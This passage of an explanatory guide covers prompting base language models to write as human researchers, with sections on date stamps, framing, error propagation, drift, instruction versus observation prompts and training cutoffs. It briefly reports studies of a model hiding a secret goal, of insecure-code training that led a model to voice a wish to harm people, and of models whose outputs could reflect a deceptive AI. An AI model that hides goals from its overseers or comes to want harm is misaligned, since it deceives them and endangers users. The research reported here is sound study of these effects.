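The difficulty is getting the model to learn to predict far ahead. If the documents arrive in a steady stream, the model practices predicting only a short way ahead. If the developer leaves large gaps between batches, the model gets very few examples of predicting across a gap. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model that reliably predicts the near future could predict further ahead by repeating the step, but none of the works discussed here tested this.

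The proposed tags for web addresses would also carry each document's date. A past date should work much like any other source label, but the model would still have to extrapolate to future dates, since it would never have seen a label for 2050. Wallat and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which Dhingra and colleagues trained a model with timestamps and found the change effective, although they studied recalling facts rather than imitating authors.

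Changing a finished model has side effects. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text raised its authenticity score in *Chronologic* from 12 to 88 but lowered its score on questions of knowledge and inference from 69 to 63. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the weights of OLMo 2 directly and brought the implied year within six years of each of eight targets. The stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023, so it conflicted with the implied year. Removing later text from training makes these repairs unnecessary but takes much more compute.

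### Choosing and testing a date

To exclude AI authors, the best date is usually the latest one before chatbots became common, which for a web page means 2021 or most of 2022. Journal articles can have slightly later dates because, as *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* points out, authors may finish them six to twelve months before publication. An article dated January 2023 was probably written without ChatGPT. A much earlier date would exclude hardly any more AI text, but it would lose useful knowledge and make pastiche more likely.

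The date should go where it appears in real documents of the same kind, which for a journal article is near the title. Placing it early may also help the model use it. Wallat and colleagues found that six models answered about 1 to 5 percent more questions correctly when the year came at the start of the question. A volume number from the right year and references that stop shortly before the date can also support it.

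Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can check whether the date has any effect. One way is to add "In 2016 there", "In 2017 there" and so on to the end of the prompt and find the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. If that year is 2023 both without a date stamp and with a stamp of 2015, the stamp has not changed the year the model treats as the present. The byline-swapping test also works with dates, using one paper from 2010 and one from 2020 on the same topic, neither of them in the model's training data.

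Another useful check is to generate 200 continuations and search them for events, products and references later than the stamp. If none contains one, the true rate is probably below 1.5 percent. Labelling the same samples blind, with all dates removed, shows whether the stamp has made AI authors less likely. In the fluoride example, a perfect date would reduce the share of AI authors from 23 percent to zero, and comparing 200 samples with the date to 200 without it would easily reveal that difference. If the share hardly falls, the evidence of an AI author is probably in the wording of the opening, and an earlier date won't remove it.

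## Framing the document as genuine research

A prompt that specifies the topic and date can still produce a joke, a story or an advertisement, because satirists, novelists and copywriters cover the same subjects as researchers in the same years. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could equally belong to a serious book on AI alignment or to an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers.

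The title's grand claims probably make the joke more likely. The harder the achievement a title claims, the fewer genuine documents fit it, but this doesn't limit the number of fakes. A field has few definitive textbooks, and alignment may have none because nobody has solved it, but anyone can write a parody of such a textbook in an afternoon.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on more observations. The prompt could show that the post was still online days later, that it didn't first appear on 1 April, that other experts had analysed it in detail and that reliable newspapers had covered it. They also suggest cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers. A signature is hard to forge, but a model that can't verify it will treat a random string of characters as equally good evidence.

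They argue that this is a minor problem that enough observations should solve, but they don't test the claim. No one seems to have published an experiment on what makes a base model write parody instead of research.

### One prompt in three stages

The following example is invented, and its claims about who would write what are guesses. The research question is what happens to children's teeth when a town stops adding fluoride to its water. The document is a review of published studies, so the model doesn't need to invent patients, although it could still invent studies. Every version is dated March 2019, which rules out most AI authors.

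The first version has only a title:

> What happens to children's teeth when towns stop fluoridating their water?

A researcher might choose this title, but so might a journalist, a worried parent with a blog, a campaign group or a toothpaste company. Most satirists would find it too dull, but it rules out few other kinds of author.

The second version adds an abstract, a list of the reviewed studies and a heading for the methods:

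> Abstract. We searched two databases for studies of tooth decay before and after the end of fluoridation. Thirteen met our criteria. Decay rose in eight and showed no clear change in five. Only six had a comparison town.
>
> Studies included: (thirteen real references)
>
> Methods

An abstract makes a parent or journalist an unlikely author. It also rules out the toothpaste company's advertising page, though not necessarily its white paper. The main alternatives to a careful researcher are now careless researchers and imitators. The heading and references add little evidence beyond the abstract, since they indicate the same journal format.

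The third version presents the same text as an archived web page, with these lines above the abstract:

> Archived copy, saved 2 September 2019. First saved 14 March 2019.
>
> Correction, 11 June 2019: An earlier version counted fourteen studies. Two of them describe the same children.
>
> Reviewer 1: The authors should say which towns also cut their school dental service.
>
> Reviewer 2: Some of these studies followed the children for under two years, which is too short for much decay to develop.

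Reviewers' comments and a correction make the document less likely to be marketing or satire, because marketers rarely publish criticism of their own case and a satirist would have to write a lot of text that isn't funny. They also seem to come from people other than the author, so they should add more evidence than another sign of journal format would. They have to come before the article, even though many journals publish reviews after it, because a base model continues from the end of the prompt.

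Someone other than a careful researcher could still have written the document. Anyone willing to invent a paper can also invent its reviewers, some novelists tell stories through fake documents, and a sincere author can pass review and still be wrong. The correction is ambiguous too, since it shows both that there was a mistake and that somebody fixed it. It makes a careful author more likely only if careful authors publish corrections more often than these other authors do.

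The longer frame also contains more of the prompt writer's own style, which is evidence that the intended author didn't write it. The prompt writer can get around this by copying a complete article, with its reviews, from a journal that publishes them, and then starting a new article below it with a title and one sentence. The real article works like the safe function in the Copilot experiment. The prompt writer should remove any frame before passing the text on, because no reviewer has seen the new article.

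### Details that contradict one another

Each invented detail in a frame could contradict another. The abstract might mention thirteen studies when the list below it has twelve, or the page's archive date might be earlier than the journal's founding. If a frame has 30 details and each has a 1 percent chance of conflicting with the rest, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent.

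Real papers contain mistakes, so a small contradiction mostly suggests a careless author. But a contradiction that no real page could contain, like the physically impossible footage in Hubinger and colleagues' video example, suggests fiction.

They consider having a second AI system generate the supporting evidence, assuming it is good enough to avoid such conflicts. But the model might then recognise the second system's work and start imitating that system. They also suggest conditioning on a verdict about the evidence, such as a classifier's report that a picture contains a dog, instead of on the picture itself. In the fluoride prompt, the line "Published after two rounds of review" could replace the two invented comments. That line is weaker evidence, but it contains fewer details that could be contradicted.

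### Praise

Praise in a prompt makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that people praise, but such text is not always true. Suppose 10 of 100 reports on a question are right. Experts endorse 60 percent of the right reports and 20 percent of the wrong ones, because those are persuasive. They endorse 6 right reports and 18 wrong ones, so an endorsement raises the chance that a report is right from 10 percent to only 25 percent. If the experts could check the result easily and endorsed only 1 percent of the wrong reports, that chance would be 87 percent.

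Endorsements are therefore most useful where errors are easy to catch, and least useful on the open questions where people most want a model's help. General praise may also lead the model to write like a marketer again, since advertisements for supplements and diet books are full of testimonials. The reviewers' comments in the third version avoid this because they are specific and mostly critical.

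### Errors in the supplied text

An error in the prompt is evidence that its author makes errors, so a model that predicts well should continue with writing of similar quality, even if it could do better.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested this on Codex, an OpenAI model built by training GPT further on public code. Each prompt contained three solved programming problems followed by a new one. In one condition the three solutions were correct, and in another each had a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions. The gap grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models are better at inferring the author's standard. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

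The Codex paper considers confusion from unfamiliar input unlikely to matter much, because the bugs were of a kind common in the training code. The design also rules out the explanation that the buggy solutions prevented Codex from solving the new problem correctly, because they belonged to other problems.

A later experiment put the error inside the unfinished program itself. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, reversed one operation in the first part of a correct solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They also collected real errors from programs that coding websites had rejected. For one model with 2 billion parameters, CodeGen-2B-Mono, the share of completed programs that passed every test was:

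| What the model received | One reversed operation | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Faulty first part | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Almost no code, only the problem | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Faulty part, rewritten before completion | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Faulty part, with the whole program repaired afterwards | 23.6% | 4.7% |

The model did worse with a faulty start than with almost no start. But these figures overstate how much an error lowers the model's standard, because a wrong first half can make a correct ending difficult or even impossible. A prompt writer faces both problems, since a wrong number in the abstract forces the rest of the article to agree with it, and a sloppy article placed above the new one may lower the new one's standard.

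In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) report a result that looks similar but probably has a different cause. Seven models completed code at places where programmers had once made a mistake, and 44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the original ones. The supplied code stopped just before the faulty line, so the models couldn't have copied these bugs from the prompt and had probably learned them in training.

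More recent tests mostly use post-trained models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and edited the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate when a long record was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected.

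*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers in the conversation lowered the performance of strong chatbots by 38 percent on spatial reasoning problems and 40 percent on coding. The damage usually grew as the mistake was repeated over more turns. Even a correct example made the models explore fewer solutions, although the coding part of that test had only five problems. A good article in the prompt may similarly lead the model to copy the article's approach as well as its care.

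Recognising an error doesn't always undo its effect. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a faulty draft solution to a number puzzle. When they correctly judged the draft to be wrong, some of Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered at least partly, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without the draft.

Chatbots may repeat a user's mistake because training has made them inclined to agree, so these later results are weaker evidence about base models than the two code experiments. None of the tests used research prose. The closest result for prose, which Andreas discusses, is that models gave fewer truthful answers after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

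Every figure and reference in a prompt is therefore worth checking before use. Dinh and colleagues' results suggest deleting any doubtful sentence you can't correct. Their method for locating bugs can help find such sentences. They subtracted each token's probability from that of the model's most likely token, and marked the line with the largest differences as suspect. Applied to a prompt, this method would pick out sentences to which the model assigns low probability, including errors and contradictions but also surprising true statements.

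### Drift in long continuations

As the model writes, its own output makes up a growing share of the text it is continuing. Mistakes in that output lower the standard of what follows, just as mistakes in the prompt do. Output that reads like a machine's work is also evidence that the author is a machine. Even very weak evidence can add up. If the odds start at 99 to 1 that the author is human, and each generated sentence is 5 percent more probable from a machine, the odds would be about even after 94 sentences.

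A perfect Bayesian predictor wouldn't drift like this on average, but Falck and colleagues found that real models don't behave like one. Drift towards a machine author requires the model to be better at recognising flaws in a text than at avoiding them. Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely, since many things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factors of a huge number, which are easy to multiply together but extremely hard to find. In a research article, the flaw could be a table whose rows don't add up to the total.

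They also describe what might happen if the model concluded that it was continuing its own output. Whatever it wrote next would then be a correct prediction, so predicting correctly would no longer require it to write what a human would say.

The best measurements on base models come from Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They compared two quantities at each position t in a text:

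Hₜ = average of −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over texts the model generated

Lₜ = the same average over human texts

Both measure how uncertain or surprised the model is at that point. If generated text were just like human text, the two would be equal. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already shown that Hₜ rises as older models, including GPT-2, write more.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written Wikipedia article or story and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' surprisal stayed level or fell slightly over human text, but their uncertainty kept rising over text they generated themselves. In the newer families, the gap between the two was only about a quarter smaller for a model ten times as large, and in the older families size made almost no difference.

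These results show that generated prose becomes less predictable, and so usually less coherent, as it gets longer, but not that the model has switched to writing as a machine author. Cao and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which the model occasionally samples a word that was rare in its training data and then has to continue from text unlike that data.

Evidence that base models recognise their own writing is thin. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain two versions of Llama-3.1-70B were about each next word in answers written by Llama and four other chatbots. The post-trained version was less uncertain on its own answers, but the base version was nearly equally uncertain on all of them. All the answers came from post-trained models, so the test can't show whether a base model distinguishes its own continuations from human prose.

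Post-trained models do seem to recognise their own writing better when it is longer. When Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama3-8b-Instruct texts without any context, it couldn't tell its own summaries of under 100 tokens from human ones, but it did well above chance on texts of about 400 tokens, which were also less formulaic. The base version's near-chance results, described earlier, suggest that it would recognise its own writing less often. Base models' text may also contain fewer signs of machine authorship, since Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that commercial detectors often classify it as human.

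### Keeping continuations short

Whichever explanation is right, shorter continuations should reduce drift. Cao and colleagues measured drift within 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words of English, so a few hundred words at a time is a sensible limit. A person can then correct each passage before the model continues. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, a corrected record restored much of the lost accuracy, though the smaller models still got worse with length alone.

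Starting fresh removes all of the model's earlier sentences from the context. To write the discussion section of the fluoride review, for example, you could return to the original human-written frame, add a short human-written summary of the findings, and generate from there. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the earlier record reduced the effect of past errors, while asking models to check their own answers didn't fully remove it. The new section may use different definitions or contradict the methods, so somebody has to put the needed facts into each summary and reconcile the sections afterwards.

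Lowering the temperature or excluding the least probable tokens also helps, because it keeps rare words from derailing the text, but Cao and colleagues note that this makes the output less diverse. It also favours the most common kind of author. If a prompt gives the target kind of author 40 percent of the probability and one other kind most of the rest, these changes could make the target less likely.

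To find where continuations of a particular prompt start to drift, you can plot Hₜ for 200 long continuations and Lₜ for real articles of the same kind, and stop generating where the two lines separate. Blind labelling can test for a change of author, which the plot can't detect. Labellers see the first and last paragraphs of each continuation separately, in random order, and judge who seems to have written each. If 75 percent of the first paragraphs read like a careful researcher but only 50 percent of the last ones do, the continuations are too long.

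## Observations compared with instructions

All the prompts described so far imitate part of a document. Most people who use language models simply tell the model what they want. For the fluoride question, the two forms might look like this:

> Write a careful review of the evidence on water fluoridation and tooth decay.

> Water fluoridation and tooth decay: a review of the evidence
>
> We looked for studies that followed children's teeth in towns with and without fluoride in the water.

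The first is an instruction-style prompt and the second an observation-style prompt. A person would take them as requests for the same thing. A base model has to predict what follows each text in a real document, and careful reviews hardly ever begin with an order to write a careful review. Such orders appear on assignment sheets, in editors' emails, in students' forum posts and in conversations with chatbots. Any of these could come next:

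- More instructions: "Use at least ten sources. Do not exceed 2,000 words. Due Friday."
- A forum reply: "We're not doing your homework. What have you found so far?"
- A student's essay: "Fluoride has been a controversial topic for many years."
- An AI assistant's answer: "Certainly! Here is a balanced overview of the evidence."

The word "careful" in an instruction doesn't help much, because it describes what the person giving the instruction wants and is weak evidence about whoever carries it out. In the observation-style prompt, the writer has already begun the review and reports what they did. An imitator could also have written those lines, but almost anyone who wrote them would go on to write a review.

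### How base models respond to each form

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, describe such failures in GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI. When the prompt was "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the model's most common failure was to add another French sentence. With the wording from OpenAI's own tests, it sometimes produced a row of blanks, as if for a student to fill in. They advise writing prompts that fit the wanted continuation but not the unwanted ones. Quotation marks around the French sentence help only a little, because French dialogue can contain them too. If the prompt instead has two lines that begin "French:" and "English:", hardly anything except a translation fits.

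They compared several prompts on a standard translation test, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations:

| Prompt | Solved examples | Smaller GPT-3 | Larger GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's wording | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's wording | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
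| "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A "masterful French translator" translates the phrase | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The two labels worked about as well with no examples as with ten. The prompt in the last row, which presents the translation as an event in a text instead of an order, also did well. With the labels, a single example made the results worse because GPT-3 treated it as an earlier part of the same story and carried its content into the translation. If a real article is placed above a new one to set the standard, its subject matter could carry over in the same way.

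These results cover only one task, and Reynolds and McDonell could not fully reproduce OpenAI's published scores. The best published score, 38.3 with 64 examples, is higher than any in the table. The results show that GPT-3 could translate much better than its response to OpenAI's zero-example prompt suggested, but they don't show that examples are useless.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that later base models also handle bare instructions badly. The models repeat the question, invent further questions, add background or give a poor answer. Lin and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. Before the instruction, they put a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.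 The averages were:

| Model and prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, instruction in a simple template | 2.90 | 3.33 | not reported |
| Base, description and three examples | 4.33 | 4.74 | 4.63 |
| Post-trained | 4.47 | 4.67 | 4.44 |

For two of the three models, the prompted base version scored higher than the post-trained one. But Lin and colleagues had rewritten the sample answers to resemble ChatGPT's, with an engaging first sentence, a numbered list and a closing summary. With plain examples and no description, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18. The prompt worked by making a chatbot the most likely author, whereas someone imitating a human researcher wants the most likely author to be human. Sample answers by a real researcher, perhaps from a published interview, might work just as well for that purpose, but this experiment did not include any.

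Lin and colleagues also checked how the base version of each post-trained model ranked the tokens in that model's answers, given the same preceding text. The post-trained model's choice was the base model's first choice for 77.7 percent of tokens and among its top three for 92.2 percent. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", and the two models differed most at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches the style of an AI assistant. The mixture formula suggests another reason for the overlap, which is that a base model can infer from the first few words of a chatbot's answer that a chatbot is writing, and then predict the rest well. If so, even a phrase such as "Here are some" in a prompt's opening could lead the base model to continue in the manner of a chatbot.

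### Why so little training makes a model answer

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good answers with the instructions removed. This training could not teach the model which answer belongs to which instruction, but the model still followed instructions afterward. A language model judge preferred its answers to those of an ordinary instruction-trained version 43.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The judge preferred the original base model's answers 2.4 percent of the time.

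The base model already had most of the necessary knowledge. In 80.4 percent of cases, it gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction, slightly more often than the instruction-trained version did. But it gave even more probability to texts that weren't answers. In terms of the mixture formula, the model could predict what a person who answers would write, but it gave a low probability to such a person writing the next text.

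Narrower training also worked, though less well. Llama-2-7B trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9 percent of comparisons, and could produce a recipe when asked for one. Training on chess games gave no improvement. Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three rules by hand to adjust the base model's predictions. The rules gradually made the text more likely to end, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The base model won 24.4 percent of comparisons with these rules.

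These comparisons, like the byline transcript, used only the most probable next token, so the win rates don't measure how often a base model would answer if its tokens were sampled randomly.

### Assistant text in the training documents

People post their chatbot conversations online, and some developers add instructions with answers to the training documents, a practice that Hewitt and colleagues described in 2024 as "becoming common". Each such document makes an AI assistant a more likely author of the text that follows an instruction. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much this changes a base model's behaviour.

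Hewitt and colleagues repeated their tests on an early version of OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data, and the base model won 4.7 percent of comparisons. The base version of Llama-2 did no better, though they had no such assurance about its training data. These results hint that any assistant text in older models' training data was not enough to make good answers their usual output. Newer base models were probably trained on far more such text.

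Text other than transcripts also shapes the assistant in a base model. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 on stories that contained pairs of characters with opposing behaviours, then used sample exchanges to make it write as a helpful, honest assistant. For all five pairs, this assistant took on the behaviour of the character who resembled it, but a prompt for a sarcastic character called Fred could reverse the preference. The researchers supplied the exchanges because they assumed that base models have no default assistant, but they don't report what the model would have done with a bare instruction.

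Developers may also add an assistant's writing to pretraining data on purpose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting an assistant's moral reflections into ordinary training documents, each after a special marker. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection. Because the marker separates the two voices, it might work like a source label, and leaving it out of a prompt might keep the assistant's voice out of the output. But "base model" would then no longer mean a model that has learned only from documents as people wrote them.

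Anyone with a base model can check how it treats instructions by giving it 50 bare instructions, sampling four continuations of each at temperature one, and counting how many are answers and how many of those answers read like a chatbot's. If most of the answers do, even an observation-style prompt should avoid anything that looks like a user's request, such as a question just before the model's continuation.

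### When the model takes an observation for a prompt

An observation-style prompt has its own weakness. If the opening is improbable, the model may infer that it is reading a prompt rather than a real document, as Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training documents contain 10,000 genuine reviews for every collected prompt that imitates a review. A modest opening about fluoride is about equally likely in either, so the model can safely treat it as genuine. An opening that contains a claim of a complete cure for tooth decay might be 100,000 times as likely in a prompt, which makes the odds 10 to 1 that the text is a prompt. An accurate predictor would then continue with more of the prompt, perhaps further claims about the cure or a note on the format of the answer. If the text seems to come from a database of prompts, the continuation could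 also be the next entry or an AI system's recorded reply.

Hubinger and colleagues consider two responses. The first is to disguise the prompt so well that the language model can't tell it from a real observation. A separate model could learn to tell prompts from real documents and reject any text it recognised as a prompt. The prompt writer could also leave out details that are impossible to fake, for the language model to fill in, and add a date and web address if its training documents had them.

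They doubt that disguise will succeed, because a prompt may have to include something that nobody can fake but the model can easily test. Leaving it out is also risky, since a document missing exactly the details that are hard to fake looks suspicious. The second model would also have to be as good at spotting prompts as the model it is meant to fool.

These doubts apply mainly to ambitious prompts. A prompt writer who wants an ordinary review of fluoridation can copy the opening of a little-known real paper, and then has nothing to disguise.

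The second response accepts that the model may recognise the prompt, and aims for a model that treats it as an observation anyway. Such a model would predict what would most likely follow if the text had appeared in its training documents, rather than how the prompt's writer would have continued it. Both rules can fit the training documents, so which one a model learns depends on what kinds of rule its network and training favour. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain which rule a model would learn, but find the intended one plausible. Even a model that has learned the intended rule could predict that the text comes from a database of prompts if the training documents include one, so developers might have to remove prompts from those documents.

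They expected AI companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only makes prompts longer is of little use. The companies have largely solved it for chatbots by training models to answer as an assistant. This differs from treating the prompt as a real document, and it doesn't help someone who wants the model to continue a document as its author would.

### What instructions do better

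An instruction takes a minute to write and can state exactly what the user wants, such as 800 words, only studies after 2010, and no discussion of cost. An observation can only suggest these requirements, because articles rarely state what they will leave out. If the first result is wrong, the user can ask for a revision, whereas with a base model the user has to change the opening and generate the text again. Instructions also don't require invented details, such as reviewers or dates, that could contradict one another.

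Post-trained models reliably recognise a request, answer it and stop, which base models often fail to do. Lin and colleagues, whose results make the strongest case for prompting base models, still say that post-training may be necessary for programming, mathematics and systems that act on their own. In these tasks, a user can often check the result, and it matters little whose voice the answer is in.

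### Is post-training a form of conditioning?

Hubinger and colleagues use "conditioning" for anything that restricts a base model's predictions to a subset, which can include further training. The clearest case is reinforcement learning with a penalty. The model writes answers, a scoring system trained on people's ratings gives each a reward r, and training raises the average reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions p. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the new probability of a text x is:

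π(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the starting probabilities, and a high reward for a text acts like strong evidence for that text.

Suppose that after "Write a careful review", 65 percent of a base model's continuations don't answer at all, 30 percent come from an AI assistant and 5 percent from a careful researcher. Raters give these rewards of 0, 3 and 2. With β at 1, the shares become 9, 86 and 5 percent. With β at 0.5, they become 0.5, 97 and 2 percent, so the researcher's share falls even though the raters liked his work. If the raters had given the researcher 3 and the assistant 2, his share would have risen to 54 percent at the same β. On this view, a post-trained model sounds like a chatbot because of what the developers rewarded,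 and different ratings could select a different author.

Some odd results of further training support the idea. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen when the request in each training example openly asks for the same insecure code. One would expect this difference if the model treats its training examples as evidence about the author, since a programmer who writes insecure code on request isn't necessarily malicious.

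Studies of models' internal states also find continuity between pretraining and post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted early in pretraining, still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that two base models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of human when steered by adding the default Assistant's direction from their post-trained versions. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant largely by selecting from human characters, but the association with being an AI came later, which suggests that post-training also adds something.

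Conditioning may also not fully explain the effects of training. The formula describes an ideal that real training may not reach, and it doesn't cover training without the penalty. Conditioning can only make texts the model could already produce more or less likely, while further training can teach new facts and skills. Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure whether the predictive view fits models trained with human feedback. Marks and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning will make models less like characters.

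In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found that post-training also changes a model's predictions of what the user will say. The Assistant's preference for harmless tasks affected these predictions in post-trained models but had little or no effect in base models. Nguyen concludes that post-training does more than install a shallow persona. The finding is weaker evidence against conditioning, because evidence about one speaker is often evidence about the other. For example, people who talk to a harmless assistant may well ask for different things.

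### Working without a base model

If post-training is conditioning, a good prompt should still be able to make the model write like other authors, though it has to overcome the evidence for the Assistant. In the example above, a cue with a likelihood ratio of 30 would raise the researcher's probability from 5 to 61 percent in the base model, but only from 2 to 40 percent in the model trained with β at 0.5. Kang and colleagues argue that a post-trained model's personality hardly depends on the context. If so, the cue would have much less effect.

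Unlike a base model, a chatbot receives an observation-style prompt as a message from a user, because the program places pasted text in the user's turn of a conversation. The full document is then one in which somebody sends an assistant half an article, and the assistant may well comment on the article rather than continue it. Some services let the user put the opening at the start of the assistant's reply instead. Marks and colleagues mention a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to continue a reply that began with a warning to itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model gave the goal as "making paperclips", a cliché from thought experiments about dangerous AI systems. A post-trained model can thus still follow the implications of an opening.

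Describing the desired author in an instruction tends to produce a caricature. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, models played a traveller with a private list of preferences, and another speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person answered that he was fine, and so did a base model. A post-trained model told to simulate the user immediately said it wanted places with outdoor seating that were safe during the COVID pandemic. On average, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and about 1 for base models. Part of the gap exists because the post-trained models copied the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to count. The base models also received only the conversation's natural format, without an instruction to simulate the user, so the test can't separate the effects of the model and the instruction.

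A chatbot told to be careful, sceptical and modest may similarly display all three traits in its first paragraph. As with base models, samples of the author's writing work better than a description. Another option is to download an open base model. All seven that Kang and colleagues tested are available, though the largest has only 24 billion parameters and will contain less knowledge than a leading chatbot.

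### Choosing a form

An observation-style prompt is better when you have a base model and care who seems to be writing, for instance if you want a review to show a researcher's judgement. Instructing a post-trained model is better when you can check the result against the request, such as when extracting figures from papers, formatting references or looking for contradictions in a draft. A bare instruction to a base model is rarely worth using except as a test.

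Some real documents contain their own instructions, which allows a prompt to combine the two forms. Commissioned reports, for example, often print what the authors were asked to do:

> Terms of reference. The committee asked us to review studies of tooth decay published before 2019, to leave out any without a comparison town, and to say how sure we are of each conclusion.
>
> 1\. The studies we found

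Terms of reference state the scope as exactly as an instruction would, and the person who writes next is still the author of a report. However, some commissioned authors write what the committee wants to hear. Nobody seems to have tested such prompts, so a sensible test would be to blindly label the apparent authors of samples generated with and without the terms of reference, and check whether including them raises the share of marketers.

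## Training only on text from before a cutoff date

Putting a 2015 date in the prompt makes a model less likely to write like an AI system, but the model has usually still been trained on plenty of AI-written text. A developer can go further and train only on documents written before a cutoff date, so the model never learns how later authors write.

Suppose a date stamp lowers the probability of an AI author to 1 percent, but a chatbot has polished the prompt's opening, making it 200 times as probable from an AI system as from a human. Under the mixture formula, the probability of an AI author then rises to 67 percent. If no AI system wrote any of the training documents, that probability starts at zero and stays there despite the factor of 200. The model has to attribute the opening to whichever humans write most like a chatbot, perhaps people who write company brochures.

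Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and writes that such a model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress". A modern model imitating text from 1918 has a century of later knowledge to suppress. A model trained only on old text could still imitate a talking machine, because novelists wrote about them long before anyone built one, but it would be imitating a novelist's idea of a machine.

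Only the developer can set a training cutoff, and it applies to every prompt, whereas a prompt writer can quickly change a date stamp. The cutoff also excludes everything the model could have learned from later text, including later research findings.

### The 2023 argument for predicting the past

Hubinger and colleagues proposed training a model only on text from the past and asking it to predict no further than the present. They mainly wanted the model to consider it less likely that a powerful AI already exists, but this training also rules out ordinary chatbots as possible authors.

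They say a cutoff leaves the developer with less text to train on and fewer useful prompts. They suggest that developers could reduce the loss by collecting the text available at the time into datasets large and rich enough to train good models well into the future. They published this in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, so datasets built then would have contained little AI writing.

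Hubinger and colleagues object to training a model on all available text and prompting it only about the past, although this would be cheaper, because the training text can contradict the prompt. For example, if a prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020, a model trained on text up to 2022 has learned that there was no such war. It might continue the prompt as fiction, or as a record that a deceptive AI has tampered with, and nobody knows in advance which. Ending the training text in 2019 avoids this contradiction.

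More typical prompts have a milder version of this problem. No later author cited the invented fluoride review from March 2019, and a very capable model trained on the later literature could notice that. A training cutoff in early 2019 would prevent the model from noticing.

### Filtering out AI writing instead

Hubinger and colleagues also consider keeping recent text and removing only what AI systems wrote. The model would then train on many human descriptions of AI systems but none of their output. They hope it would learn that its "camera" (the process that collects its training documents) never records AI output, and so would never predict any.

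The filter would have to be extremely good. Suppose 24 of every 100 recent web pages contain AI text, roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues found in August 2026. A filter that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly discards 2 percent of the human pages leaves 1.2 AI pages among about 76, or 1.6 percent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once any AI text gets through, the model is very unlikely to learn never to predict AI text, because that rule no longer fits the training data. For someone who only wants a better prompt, a fall from 24 to 1.6 percent is still valuable. But the AI pages that get through will be those that read most like a person's work, so their share among careful-looking research could be well above 1.6 percent. Xu and colleagues also found that detectors often classify the output of base models as human, so a filter built on detectors would miss much of that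 output.

Even if a filter removed all AI text from the training data, the model might not learn to predict only human text. It could instead learn to predict "pages that this detector accepts", which would include well-disguised AI text. Developers don't know how to control what a model infers about how its training documents were collected.

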